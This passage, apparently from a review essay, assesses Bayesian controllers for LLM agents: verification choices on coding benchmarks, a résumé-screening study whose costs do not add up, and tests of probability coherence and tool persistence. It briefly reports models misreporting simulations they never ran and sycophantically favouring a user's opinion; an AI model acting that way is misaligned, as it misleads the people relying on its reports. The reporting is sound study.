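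The one-step controller compares verifying now, stopping, generating another program, and calling one critic before deciding. (The printed formula assumes that the controller always verifies after calling a critic. The critic would then be worthless, because its report doesn't change the belief on average, so the experiment presumably also let the controller stop at that point.) The planning controller solves the Bellman equation up to three steps ahead, using a grid of 51 possible beliefs.

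The two controllers also calculate the value of a new program differently. The one-step controller assumes that the new program is as likely to be correct as the generator's average first attempt. The planning controller uses measured chances that a rewrite fixes a broken program or breaks a working one. The paper reports only one fix rate, about 7 per cent for hard LiveCodeBench problems.

The eight rivals keep no belief:

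- Always verify runs the verifier on the first program.
- Best of three generates three programs, verifies each and keeps the best.
- A gate runs one critic, then verifies after a pass and generates again after a failure. There is one gate for each of the three critics.
- The fixed pipeline runs all three critics and verifies only if all of them pass the program.
- Self-Refine has the generator criticise and rewrite its program after each failed verification, up to four times.
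- Reflexion does the same but also keeps written notes on earlier failures.

A verified correct program earns 100 units. The study reports each policy's average utility per task relative to always running the verifier on the first program, so a positive score means the policy did better than that baseline.

Papamarkou and colleagues generated three programs per task before testing the Bayesian controllers. When a controller requested another program, it received the next one from this pool. Self-Refine and Reflexion ran live and could revise their programs in response to failures. A comparison between the two groups therefore reflects the quality of the rewriting as well as the quality of the control.

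### Gains from giving up

On the two SWE-Bench benchmarks, the study used its high-penalty setting, which deducts 90 units for verification. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-Bench Lite, both Bayesian controllers beat always verifying by 67.3 units per task. The syntax gate beat it by 39.7 units, the language-model gate by 32.3 and the fixed pipeline by 29.3. Self-Refine, Reflexion and best of three all did worse than always verifying. Across the 12 SWE-Bench pairings, the Bayesian controllers beat always verifying by 43 to 75 units and tied with each other every time.

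These are by far the largest gains in the study, but they don't show that the beliefs or the critics helped. Haiku's first program was correct on only 21 per cent of the SWE-Bench Lite tasks, so verifying everything loses about 69 units per task, while giving up at once loses nothing. Judging by the measured pass rates, giving up on every task in all 12 pairings would have gained about 62 units on average, and the controllers gained 64. On SWE-Bench Lite, the gain of 67.3 is exactly what a controller would get by giving up on all 75 test tasks if 17 of the first programs were correct.

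None of the eight methods compared with the Bayesian controllers gives up without checking anything. A one-line rule that skips verification whenever the generator's pass rate is below 90 per cent would probably have performed as well as the Bayesian controllers.

Better critics could not have changed this result much. When giving up is the best choice without further evidence, perfect information is worth 10 units for each correct program, the amount left from the 100 after verification. At Haiku's pass rate of 21 per cent, that is 2.1 units per task, less than the 5 units that the language-model critic alone costs. Even for the generator with the highest pass rate on SWE-Bench, 52 per cent, it would be only 5.2 units.

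(The scores for best of three don't fit its description. Two extra verifications at 90 units each would leave it at least 100 units behind always verifying on SWE-Bench, but the study's table puts it only 9 to 51 units behind.)

### Small gains and a systematic error

In the other 42 pairings, verification costs 5 units and each critic costs 1. One passage in the appendix lists some of these pairings under the expensive setting, but their scores fit the cheap one. The table shows a selection.

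| Benchmark and generator | First programs correct | Public-test gate | Reflexion | One-step controller | Planning controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench hard, Qwen3-Coder | 10% | −12.8 | −15.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench hard, gpt-oss-20b | 39% | +5.1 | +25.8 | −17.0 | +4.0 |
| LiveCodeBench medium, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | −10.0 | +10.6 | −17.3 | +2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench easy, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | −11.0 | −0.1 | −15.7 | +1.9 |
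| LiveCodeBench easy, GPT-5 mini | 53% | +10.8 | +4.3 | −9.1 | under +1 |
| MBPP+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | −1.4 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |

One of the Bayesian controllers scored highest in about 13 of the 42 pairings, the public-test gate in 11 and Reflexion in six. In nearly all the rest, no method beat always verifying. The planning controller gained roughly one unit per task on average. The test sets are small. The hard LiveCodeBench set has about 26 tasks, so each task solved changes the score by 3.8 units.

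The one-step controller did worse than always verifying in 18 of the 42 pairings, by up to 19 units. Most of this shortfall comes from how it values a new program. For Haiku on the easy LiveCodeBench problems, the controller gives another program a 33 per cent chance of being correct. After subtracting 10 units for generating the program and 5 for verifying it, it calculates an expected gain of 18. But if the first program has failed its tests, the problem is probably harder than average, and Haiku will probably fail again. If the true chance were 7 per cent, as for rewrites on the hard problems, another attempt would lose 8 units on average.

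This formula makes generating again look worthwhile whenever the generator's pass rate is above 15 per cent. The pass rate was above that level in 17 of the 18 pairings where the one-step controller lost. The controller gained in four of the five pairings below it. The controller updated its belief about each program correctly but used a bad model of what would happen next.

The planning controller avoids the mistake because it has measured how often a rewrite works. Papamarkou and colleagues say that planning ahead helps only where rewrites fix at least 15 per cent of broken programs, but their table suggests that it also helps where rewrites rarely work, because it keeps the controller from trying them.

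The public-test gate has a similar flaw, since it always generates another program after a failure. For Haiku on the easy problems, the public tests are nearly perfect, with correct programs passing 98 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. If the gate stopped after a failure instead, it would avoid verifying the 67 per cent of programs that are wrong. This would save about 3.3 units per task, and the tests would use 1 unit. The net gain would be 2.3 units, about the same as the planning controller's 1.9. The study didn't test this version of the gate.

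The planning controller seems mostly to have found the right simple rule for each pairing. This is useful in itself, because an engineer who has to pick one policy for all 54 pairings doesn't know in advance which rule suits which. The planning controller was never more than 5 units worse than always verifying, while the public-test gate was up to 14 units worse and Reflexion up to 268. Reflexion's worst results came on SWE-Bench, where it kept verifying rewrites that still failed, at 90 units per verification.

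Reflexion gained 25.8 units with gpt-oss-20b on the hard problems. A critic could not have saved that much, because at a verification cost of 5, even perfect information about the first program is worth less than 5 units. Larger gains must come from producing a better program, and the Bayesian controllers could only choose among stored programs.

### Three regimes

To find out when each policy wins, Papamarkou and colleagues varied the cost of verification from 1 to 200 units and the reward from 1 to 400. With 13 costs, 10 rewards and 54 pairings, this gave 7,020 cases. They sorted the results by the ratio of the cost to the reward:

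- Below a ratio of about 0.1, always verifying usually wins, because a critic costs about as much as the verification it might save. This also holds when the first program is almost certain to be correct.
- Between about 0.1 and 1, the public-test gate often wins, provided that the public tests predict the hidden ones well.
- Above about 1, the Bayesian controllers win.

They describe the third regime as one where verification has a high cost and the critics are informative but imperfect, so combining several of them is useful. The theory behind this is sound, but the results at high ratios of verification cost to reward are poor evidence for it. If the cost of verifying equals the reward for a correct program, verification brings no net gain even when the program is certain to be correct, so the best policy is to give up immediately without calling any critics.

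Evidence is most valuable when verification costs are intermediate. If a generator is right half the time and the reward is 100, perfect information is worth 2.5 units when verification costs 5, 25 units when it costs 50, and 5 units when it costs 90. Both of the study's main cost settings are near the ends of the range, so a controller has little to gain from evidence in either.

The middle of the range is also where one good test can provide nearly all the benefit. In the earlier example with two independent critics, using one earned 22.5 units, and adding the second raised this to only 23.1.

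Bayesian control has more room to help when tests are weak. On MBPP+, correct programs by Haiku pass the public tests only 35 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, and the gap for the language-model critic is 28 points. As the cost of verification rose from 1 to 100, the best-scoring method changed from always verifying to the public-test gate, and then to the Bayesian controllers. This is probably the study's best candidate for a real benefit from combining imperfect critics. But Haiku solves 79 per cent of these problems, so giving up also beats always verifying once verification costs more than 79 units. The scores don't show whether the Bayesian controllers did better by combining critics or by giving up.

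The study's prices also differ from the delays it measured. On LiveCodeBench, the full hidden tests took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds and the language-model critic took about 1.5 to 1.7 seconds, but the study sets the verifier's price at five times the critic's. If only waiting time mattered, nobody would call a slow, fallible critic before a fast, reliable verifier. On SWE-Bench, the typical verification took about 11 minutes in one group of runs and under a second in another, so the single price of 90 doesn't represent the delay in either group.

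The generators in the study are now well behind the best available, and the effect of using stronger ones would depend on the cost of verification. If that cost is low, a higher pass rate strengthens the case for always verifying. At a cost of 90, critics become more useful as the pass rate rises, then less so. Perfect information is worth 5 units at a pass rate of 50 per cent, 9 at 90 per cent, 4.5 at 95 per cent and 0.9 at 99 per cent.

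A stronger generator could also make public tests less informative, because its remaining mistakes may be the ones those tests miss. There is some sign of this on HumanEval+. Correct programs from Qwen2.5-Coder, which solves 84 per cent of the problems, pass the public tests at a rate 75 percentage points higher than its incorrect ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solves 94 per cent, the gap is only 27 points. The other benchmarks show no such clear pattern, and Papamarkou and colleagues attribute the differences more to the benchmarks than to the generators.

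Pass rates may not approach 100 per cent in practice, because people tend to give stronger generators harder work. A generator that solves nearly all of HumanEval+ can still fail on most changes to a large software project.

Simple rules also roughly matched the fuller calculations in the earlier tests on Mozilla's failed software-test jobs and with Pandora's Router.

### The résumé experiment

Amin's study, from January 2026, reports a much larger advantage for Bayesian control. It covers 1,000 invented applicants for software engineering jobs and uses these costs in dollars:

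| Action | Clear reject | Borderline | Qualified | Exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Phone interview | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Full interview | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

The controller treats five models' typicality ratings as likelihoods and values a phone interview with the shortcut described in the previous section:

value ≈ 0.7 × [min over *a* of Σ *b*(*s*) *C*(*a*, *s*) − Σ *b*(*s*) min over *a* of *C*(*a*, *s*)]

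Here *b*(*s*) is the belief in state *s* and *C*(*a*, *s*) is the cost of action *a* in that state. The expression in brackets is the value of perfect information. The controller holds a phone interview only if this value exceeds $150 and the five models' ratings differ enough.

To create each applicant, Amin drew a state at random, with probabilities of 65, 25, 8 and 2 per cent, then drew a university, work history and other details to match. GPT-4o wrote the résumés and was also one of the five models that rated them. The state descriptions given to the models mention many of the same details, so the experiment mainly tests whether the models can identify the state used to generate a résumé. Three recruiters looked at 100 of the résumés, and their majority view matched the intended state for 89.

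| Method | Reported cost | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, interview if the score is at least 7 | $856,000 | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o, tuned threshold | $782,000 | 74.3% |
| Average score of five models, tuned threshold | $724,000 | 75.8% |
| Majority vote of five models | $698,000 | 76.1% |
| Full Bayesian controller | $562,000 | 82.4% |
| Controller with GPT-4o only | $688,000 | 75.1% |
| Controller reading all evidence at once | $665,000 | 77.3% |
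| Controller that always holds a phone interview | $612,000 | 81.2% |
| Controller that never holds one | $641,000 | 78.9% |
| Controller ignoring disagreement between models | $587,000 | 80.6% |
| Controller with equal priors | $794,000 | 71.2% |

In Amin's test, the Bayesian controller saved $220,000, or 28 per cent, compared with the best single-model baseline, which cost $782,000. It saved $136,000, or 19 per cent, compared with the majority vote. Amin's headline figure is a saving of $294,000, or 34 per cent, over the "best" single-model baseline, but the baseline used for that figure cost $856,000.

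The last six rows of the table are ablations, which change one part of the controller at a time. Using equal priors raised the cost most, by $232,000, and relying on GPT-4o alone raised it by $126,000. The costs are incompatible with the experiment's design, although it is plausible that realistic base rates matter this much when two thirds of the applicants are clear rejects.

### Why the résumé costs don't add up

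About 250 of the 1,000 applicants should be borderline. Rejecting one costs $5,000, and a full interview costs $2,500. Amin's algorithm allows only those two final decisions, so even a controller that knew every applicant's true state would spend about $625,000. The Bayesian controller reportedly spent $562,000, including about $41,000 on phone interviews. Even with no mistakes, it could have spent this little only if the random draw produced no more than 208 borderline applicants, about three standard deviations below the expected number.

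The reported number of interviews makes the discrepancy larger. The controller gave 124 applicants a full interview. Even if these included all of the roughly 100 qualified and exceptional applicants, only 24 interviews were left for borderline ones. The other 226 borderline applicants would have been rejected at $5,000 each, for a total of at least $1.19 million.

A phone interview may also be a final decision, since Amin's accuracy measure counts it as the right action for a borderline applicant. In that case, giving everyone a phone interview and stopping there would cost $150,000, or $300,000 if the fee counts twice, as Amin's formula for total cost implies. Both figures are far below the Bayesian controller's $562,000, and this policy needs no résumés. So the result is either practically impossible or much worse than this policy, depending on how one reads the rules.

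Other figures conflict too:

- Amin reports phone interviews with 142 qualified applicants, but there should be only about 80 in the whole sample.
- A controller that never holds phone interviews can't take the "right" action for any borderline applicant, so its accuracy should be at most about 75 per cent. Amin reports 78.9.
- The algorithm requires both disagreement between the models and a sufficient value of information before it holds a phone interview. Dropping the disagreement requirement can't reduce the number of interviews, yet Amin reports a fall from 273 to 241.

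The paper also contains signs of an unfinished draft. Its derivation of the belief at which a full interview becomes worthwhile includes the words "Wait—that doesn't seem right. Let me recalculate." The paper then reverses its advice on the same applicant more than once before arriving at a threshold of 5.88 per cent.

The dollar figures and the ablations therefore provide essentially no evidence that Bayesian control saves money. The design is still worth testing, because its cost table is explicit and a company could replace the invented applicants with real ones whose later performance it knows.

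### Applying Bayes' rule to actions

*Bayesian Language Decision* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule differently. Its method, BLaDe, combines a fast "actor" model, which returns a probability for each available action, with a slower planner model, which occasionally describes a state worth reaching. In a household task, for example, the planner might write that the agent should have the watch. The actor then has to weigh this target against its recent observations and actions.

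BLaDe asks the actor for its probabilities three times: with the current observation alone (π₀), with the four most recent actions and their results added (πₕ), and with the planner's target added instead (πₚ). It picks the action with the highest score:

score(*a*) = πₕ(*a*) × (πₚ(*a*) / π₀(*a*))^*w*

The derivation treats πₕ as a prior over actions and the planned future as evidence. The likelihood is the chance that an action leads to the target, which would be hard to predict directly. By Bayes' rule, that chance is proportional to P(*a* | observation, target) / P(*a* | observation), and the actor can estimate both probabilities. The exponent *w* controls how much weight the evidence gets, and *w* = 1 gives the ordinary rule.

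Suppose the actor assigns 0.5 to looking around and 0.2 to opening a drawer, given the recent history. Suppose also that adding the target lowers the value for looking around from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the value for opening the drawer from 0.1 to 0.3. With *w* = 1, the scores are 0.25 and 0.6, so the agent opens the drawer.

The derivation assumes that, once the current observation and the action are known, the history adds no information about whether the target will come about. This assumption often fails when part of the world is hidden. For example, an agent that has already found a drawer empty still knows this when it sees only the closed drawer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and that the three sets of answers may not fit any single probability model.

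They tested three actors on four text-based environments, with GPT-6 Sol as the planner. At *w* = 2, the average success rate rose from 14.8 per cent for the actor alone to 40.4 per cent. But the actor alone saw neither the history nor the plan. The more informative rival gives the actor the observation, the history and the target in a single prompt. Huang and colleagues ran it with two of the actors in three of the environments:

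| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Actor with the current observation only | 11.8% |
| Actor with history | 27.7% |
| Actor with history and target in one prompt | 36.1% |
| BLaDe, *w* = 0.5 | 32.9% |
| BLaDe, *w* = 2 | 37.5% |

The single prompt gave about 95 per cent of BLaDe's improvement over the bare actor. BLaDe was clearly better in BabyAI, where agents follow instructions in a grid of rooms. Its success rates there were 65 and 54 per cent with the two actors, compared with 53 and 46 per cent for the single prompt. The single prompt did better in the dungeon game MiniHack with both actors, and in the puzzle game Baba Is AI with one of them. Over 365 tasks, BLaDe made 2.7 to 2.8 times as many calls to the actor and had two more successes with one actor and 12 more with the other.

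This is only loosely relevant as a test of Bayesian control. BLaDe has no utilities or prices, and it calls the planner on a fixed schedule instead of estimating whether another plan would be worth its cost. The setting that beat the single prompt, *w* = 2, also counts the evidence from the plan twice. Huang and colleagues tried the ordinary Bayesian weight, *w* = 1, only with one actor on 73 tasks, and didn't compare it with the single prompt.

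## Controllers that keep no explicit probabilities

In many agent systems, a language model runs the loop itself. In the widely used ReAct format, which Yao and others introduced in 2022, the model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it writes an answer. Because the model decides when to stop as part of the text it generates, no component has to calculate a belief or compare the price of a call with its value. In *Position*, Papamarkou and colleagues call such prompting the current default. They concede there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities holds these systems back, but expect this lack to matter more as tasks get longer and involve more tools.

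Anthropic's engineers described a larger version in June 2025. In their research system, a lead model plans the work, starts subagents that search in parallel, and decides from their reports whether to continue. The lead model's prompt contains rules of thumb for effort, such as one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten subagents for complex research. The description covers prompts, tools and testing, but no calculation of beliefs or the value of information.

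A language model that controls a loop without keeping explicit probabilities could still act as if it had a belief. One way to investigate this is to ask the model for probabilities and check whether they are consistent with each other.

### Whether language models update coherently

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models a list of observations whose order doesn't matter, such as 50 coin flips, and had the models generate more. This is a form of the martingale check from the first section. Generated flips add no information about the coin, so a Bayesian's predictions shouldn't drift on average. Most models passed over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more models drifted over 100. When the observations came from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

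The test matters for any controller that has a model imagine future results, as Amin suggested for valuing phone interviews. If the imagined results shift the belief on average, the controller will misjudge the value of real results. But the models tested are now several generations old, and they produced their numbers without reasoning first.

Training can bring a model closer to Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a simulated travel assistant that isn't told the user's preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without specific training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants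 the cheapest option. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and another on the flights that users preferred.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) retested these models. The copy of Gemma 2 9B trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant made the same recommendation as the assistant 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the copy trained on true preferences and about a third, the chance rate, for the untrained model. This measure favours the copy trained to imitate the assistant. Even so, training on the guesses of an assistant that makes mistakes can be more useful than training on the correct answers. A likely reason is that the evidence in the early rounds was not enough to work out the true answer, whereas the Bayesian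 assistant's guess shows what the evidence supports.

A model that runs the loop also reads text that shows what the user hopes for, and this can distort its estimates. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for a prior, the likelihoods of some evidence, and a posterior. They compared each model's stated posterior with the one that Bayes' rule gives from its stated prior and likelihoods. The typical gap was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral 7B.

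To measure sycophancy, Atwell and colleagues added an opinion to the prompt. Because an opinion can be genuine evidence, they attributed the same one either to the user or to a named stranger and compared the effects. Attributing it to the user rather than the stranger multiplied the odds in its favour by 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 3.2 for Llama 3.2 1B. Training the Llama model on its own most consistent answers cut that factor to 1.13, so it barely favoured the user's opinion over the stranger's. But the stranger's opinion, which had almost no effect before training, now nearly doubled the odds.

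### Newer models, with time to reason

Much of this incoherence may come from making models answer immediately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models in invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior and the probability of each result for each class, so the correct posterior could be calculated. Without a reasoning phase, five open models gave probabilities far from it. Their final probability for the right class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

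With reasoning on, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian program throughout. In a harder version, where the posterior had no exact formula, models that could only reason sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run. With a Python tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

A modern model can apply Bayes' rule when given the prior and the likelihoods. Estimating those is the hard part, and the remaining arithmetic doesn't need a language model. The models in this test typically spent thousands of tokens rechecking a posterior they had already found. Long tasks may also be harder. In 20 Questions, where the models had to supply their own likelihoods, the best models stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports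 that models' updates in strategic games fit Bayes' rule less closely as play goes on.

Coherence also depends on whether the model gives its answers in the same conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked models for probabilities of related future events and looked for a Dutch book, a set of bets at the model's odds that loses money whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of two outcomes must occur and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Someone who bets on both at those prices, with the winning bet paying 1, spends 1.1 and gets back 1. When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and type of inconsistency. Within a single chat, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

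A system that gives each subagent its own context is in the worse of these positions. Filbry and colleagues therefore recommend storing the belief explicitly, although they think reasoning models may no longer need a framework as strict as the one Choudhury and colleagues built for 20 Questions.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models using separate chats. One kind of question concerns a claim reported by a source that may be careful or careless. The model estimates four probabilities: that the claim is true, that the source is careful, that the claim is true if the source is careful, and that it is true if the source is careless. The first estimate should equal the average of the last two, weighted by how likely the source is to be careful or careless. The gap averaged only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had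 the largest gap, equivalent to about 9 points near a probability of 50 per cent. Longer reasoning didn't explain the difference, since the two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer and three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

Coherence didn't make the models accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimates were off by the equivalent of about 8 percentage points for a true probability near 50 per cent, roughly four times its incoherence. Some error was unavoidable because two thirds of the items gave rates only in words such as "usually". For every model, more incoherent answers also tended to have larger errors, so an engineer could use incoherence to flag doubtful estimates without knowing any outcomes.

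### Knowing that a tool has failed, and using it anyway

Good probabilities help a controller only if its actions follow from them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, measured judgments and actions separately. Their agents answered two-step questions by searching ten paragraphs, with a limit of eight actions. When the search tool failed, it returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. The researchers varied the failures between runs: the tool always failed, recovered after one to three failures, broke down partway, or always worked. Neither leaving at the first failure nor always persisting was therefore the right policy.

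After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange. When the source had failed, every model whose judgments they recorded called its results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7 per cent of questions, and Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292.

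Claude Haiku 4.5 often kept searching when it could have answered correctly. It reached five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory. Overestimating the value of another search doesn't fully explain this persistence. Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

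An agent that simply answers late could appear to respond to accumulated failures, so Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step. An agent that acts on the evidence should answer more often after an unbroken run of useless results than after a run that included a useful one. All four open models answered less often after the unbroken run, by 2 to 11 percentage points. Part of that may be reasonable, since a useful result gives an agent something to base an answer on. But a further analysis that separated this effect from that of repeated useless results still found no tendency in the smaller models to stop as those results accumulated.

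The researchers then tried telling the agents more:

- Permission to answer from memory made Qwen3-8B answer early whether or not the source was about to recover, and barely changed the other two small models.
- A stated budget, with a counter and a warning that unanswered questions counted as wrong, made the small models answer mostly on the last action. When the budget doubled, they made about twice as many calls to the failing source, with no gain in success.
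- The rule "answer after five useless results in a row", written in the prompt, affected Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B in the intended way, but only partly.
- A stated price per call, added to the budget, left the small models answering at the deadline. Only Qwen3-32B responded partly to the evidence.
- A running count of useless results, shown at every step, didn't make the small models stop on the count.

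Finally, they had the surrounding software enforce the rule. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software allowed it only to answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over all the patterns of failure.

| Model | Unaided | Budget stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced | Budget stated, rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 32.8 | 20.6 | 23.7 | 37.5 |
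| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 32.8 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 46.4 | 43.9 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 | 58.1 | 52.6 | 57.2 | 57.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1 | – | – | 59.8 | – |

On sources that failed throughout, enforcement raised success for every model tested. Success for Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model, rose from 40 to 51 per cent. Without enforcement, Sonnet was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence, but it still used its whole budget on 45 per cent of the questions where the rule would have intervened. The main findings held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task. The agents recognised failed results less reliably when these were on topic but unhelpful, but enforcement still helped.

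These results are good evidence for putting the stopping decision outside the model, but weaker evidence that the agents' judgments made the rule work. The rule beat a version that called results useless just as often, but at random steps, by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B gained 6.5 points from enforcement, so more than half of its gain seems to have come from being forced to answer. A simple check for shared words between the question and the result worked about as well as the agent's own judgment. For two of the models in the table, stating the budget was at least as effective as enforcing the rule if calls cost nothing.

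The rule that helped counted useless results in a row and kept no posterior. Under simple assumptions, though, such a count leads to the same choices as a posterior would. Suppose one source in five has permanently failed and returns only useless results, while a working source returns a useless result half the time. Each useless result then doubles the odds of failure, so five in a row raise them from 1 to 4 to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. A useful result shows that the source was working, so the count starts again.

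The rule doesn't include a way to set the count. Zhang and colleagues chose five by trying several values on 100 questions, with sources that recovered after at most three failures. They note that if a source takes longer to recover, the rule can give up just before it does. A Bayesian controller could recalculate the count from the rate of permanent failure. If only one source in 50 failed for good, for example, the controller would need nine useless results to reach the same 89 per cent. But someone would have to know that rate, and tuning a count on past tasks may be easier than estimating it.

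### Controllers trained by trial and error

Reinforcement learning lets an engineer build a controller without a probability model. The controller is a neural network that takes in the messages so far and outputs a probability for each possible action. It attempts many tasks and receives a reward for each, such as the value of a success minus the price of its calls. Training then makes the actions that led to above-average rewards more likely. The network's probabilities describe what it will do and aren't beliefs about the task, so a 0.9 probability of calling the verifier doesn't mean that the program has a 90 per cent chance of being correct.

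An advantage of this approach over multiplying likelihood ratios is that nobody has to model how the critics' errors are related. If two critics always make the same mistakes, calling the second adds cost without improving the outcome, so the rewards will be lower.

In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025), a small open model answers a question, and GPT-4o checks the answer and offers its own. A controller then accepts one of the two answers or asks for another round, with a maximum of four rounds. Si and colleagues trained a three-layer network to make this choice, using at most 1,000 questions, and compared it with GPT-4o prompted to make the same choice. They tested each combination of two question sets and two small models, and the trained controller cost 64 to 75 per cent less than the prompted GPT-4o.

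The trained controller was less reliable than the prompted one in three of the four tests. Si and colleagues counted a question as covered if the controller chose the correct answer or if neither model ever produced one. The prompted controller covered between 78 and 93 per cent of questions. The trained controller covered between 70 and 83 per cent in three tests and 86 per cent in the fourth, so it fell short of its training target of 90 per cent in all four.

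*LoRA-Guided PPO for Cost-Aware and Compute-Efficient Agent Orchestration* first trained a controller to imitate hand-written rules, then improved it by reinforcement learning. On a tool-use benchmark, the controller completed every task, and its cost per success was 12 per cent lower than with reinforcement learning alone. In a synthetic flight-planning test, its cost per success was 27 per cent lower than that of a rule-based controller.

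A reward for correct answers doesn't necessarily teach a controller when to abandon a tool. Zhang and colleagues also tested Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning on questions of the same kind. When the source had failed, the agent answered from memory after one or two searches on 27 per cent of questions and kept searching until its budget ran out on 45 per cent. At any given step, it was no more likely to answer if the source had been failing for longer.

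### Memory that works like a belief

A controller that keeps no explicit probabilities may still learn something that works like a belief. Suppose a network learns to predict the next flip of many different coins, whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the network minimises its average penalty by giving heads a probability of 8/12, which is also what Bayes' rule gives with a uniform prior. The mix of coins in training plays the role of that prior, so nobody has to supply one. To predict well after any sequence, the network has to keep track of how many heads and tails it has seen, and those counts are all the data that Bayes' rule needs.

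Pedro Ortega and others made this argument in 2019, and the 2020 study by Mikulik and others, mentioned in the first section, supported it with experiments on prediction and gambling tasks. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* applies the same idea to language models that learn from examples in a prompt, because a Bayesian predictor adapts fastest, on average, to tasks like those it was trained on. Real language models fit this account only partly. For example, *Everything Is Prediction* notes that their predictions can depend on the order of the examples when it should make no difference.

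Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for such beliefs inside the flight-recommendation models. Using simple linear formulas, they could estimate the Bayesian assistant's probabilities for the user's preferences from activity in the network's middle layers. These estimates were more accurate for the copy trained on the assistant's recommendations than for the copy trained on true preferences. When the researchers replaced the second copy's internal beliefs with those of the first, its recommendations became more Bayesian, but still less so than the first copy's. Training had therefore changed both the beliefs and how the model used them.

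Reading a belief out of a network is still a poor substitute for storing it as a number. In the same study, the accuracy of the decoded belief didn't predict how closely a model's choices matched the Bayesian ones, so finding a sensible belief inside the network doesn't show that the controller is acting on it. An engineer would also have to retrain the network to change a tool's assumed failure rate or the assumed harm from a wrong answer, unless the network had learned to take those figures as inputs.

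*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a compromise in which a language model learns from a Bayesian teacher to write down its beliefs. Before recommending a film, the model writes its estimate of the user's tastes and the resulting score for each candidate, then picks the film with the highest score. A person can at least check that the recommendation follows from the scores.

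### Confidence bounds and model selection

Other methods come with mathematical guarantees and need no prior. Papamarkou and colleagues discuss several of these as alternatives to Bayesian control, but argue that such methods make it hard to connect uncertainty about the current task to the consequences of acting on it. How far this is true varies by method.

Confidence-bound methods, which some of the routers in an earlier section use, choose the model that would be best if each were as good as the data plausibly allow. The standard rule, UCB1, gives each model the score

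average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of tasks so far and *n* is the number that this model has handled. Suppose that after 100 tasks one model has solved 63 of 90 and another 6 of 10. Their averages are 0.70 and 0.60, but their scores are 1.02 and 1.56, so the next task goes to the less-tested model. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer proved in 2002 that the expected total shortfall from always using the best model grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks. The proof requires rewards between 0 and 1, and for each model a fixed average and independent results.

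UCB1 has no prior, so misleading benchmark scores can't bias it, but it can't benefit from reliable ones either. Its score of 1.56 isn't a probability, so a controller can't use it to decide whether this program is worth verifying. Like Thompson sampling, UCB1 doesn't account for how many tasks remain.

Online model selection chooses between whole decision methods. *Efficient Sequential Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) uses it to choose between a language model, which makes sensible choices from the start but doesn't improve, and a conventional learning algorithm, which starts badly and gets better. At each step the system picks a method at random, then uses the loss to adjust the probability of picking each. It divides each loss by the probability of having picked that method, to correct for picking some methods more often than others. For example,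 if it picks the language model 10 per cent of the time and the loss is 0.8, it records a loss of 8, which averages out to 0.8 over all steps.

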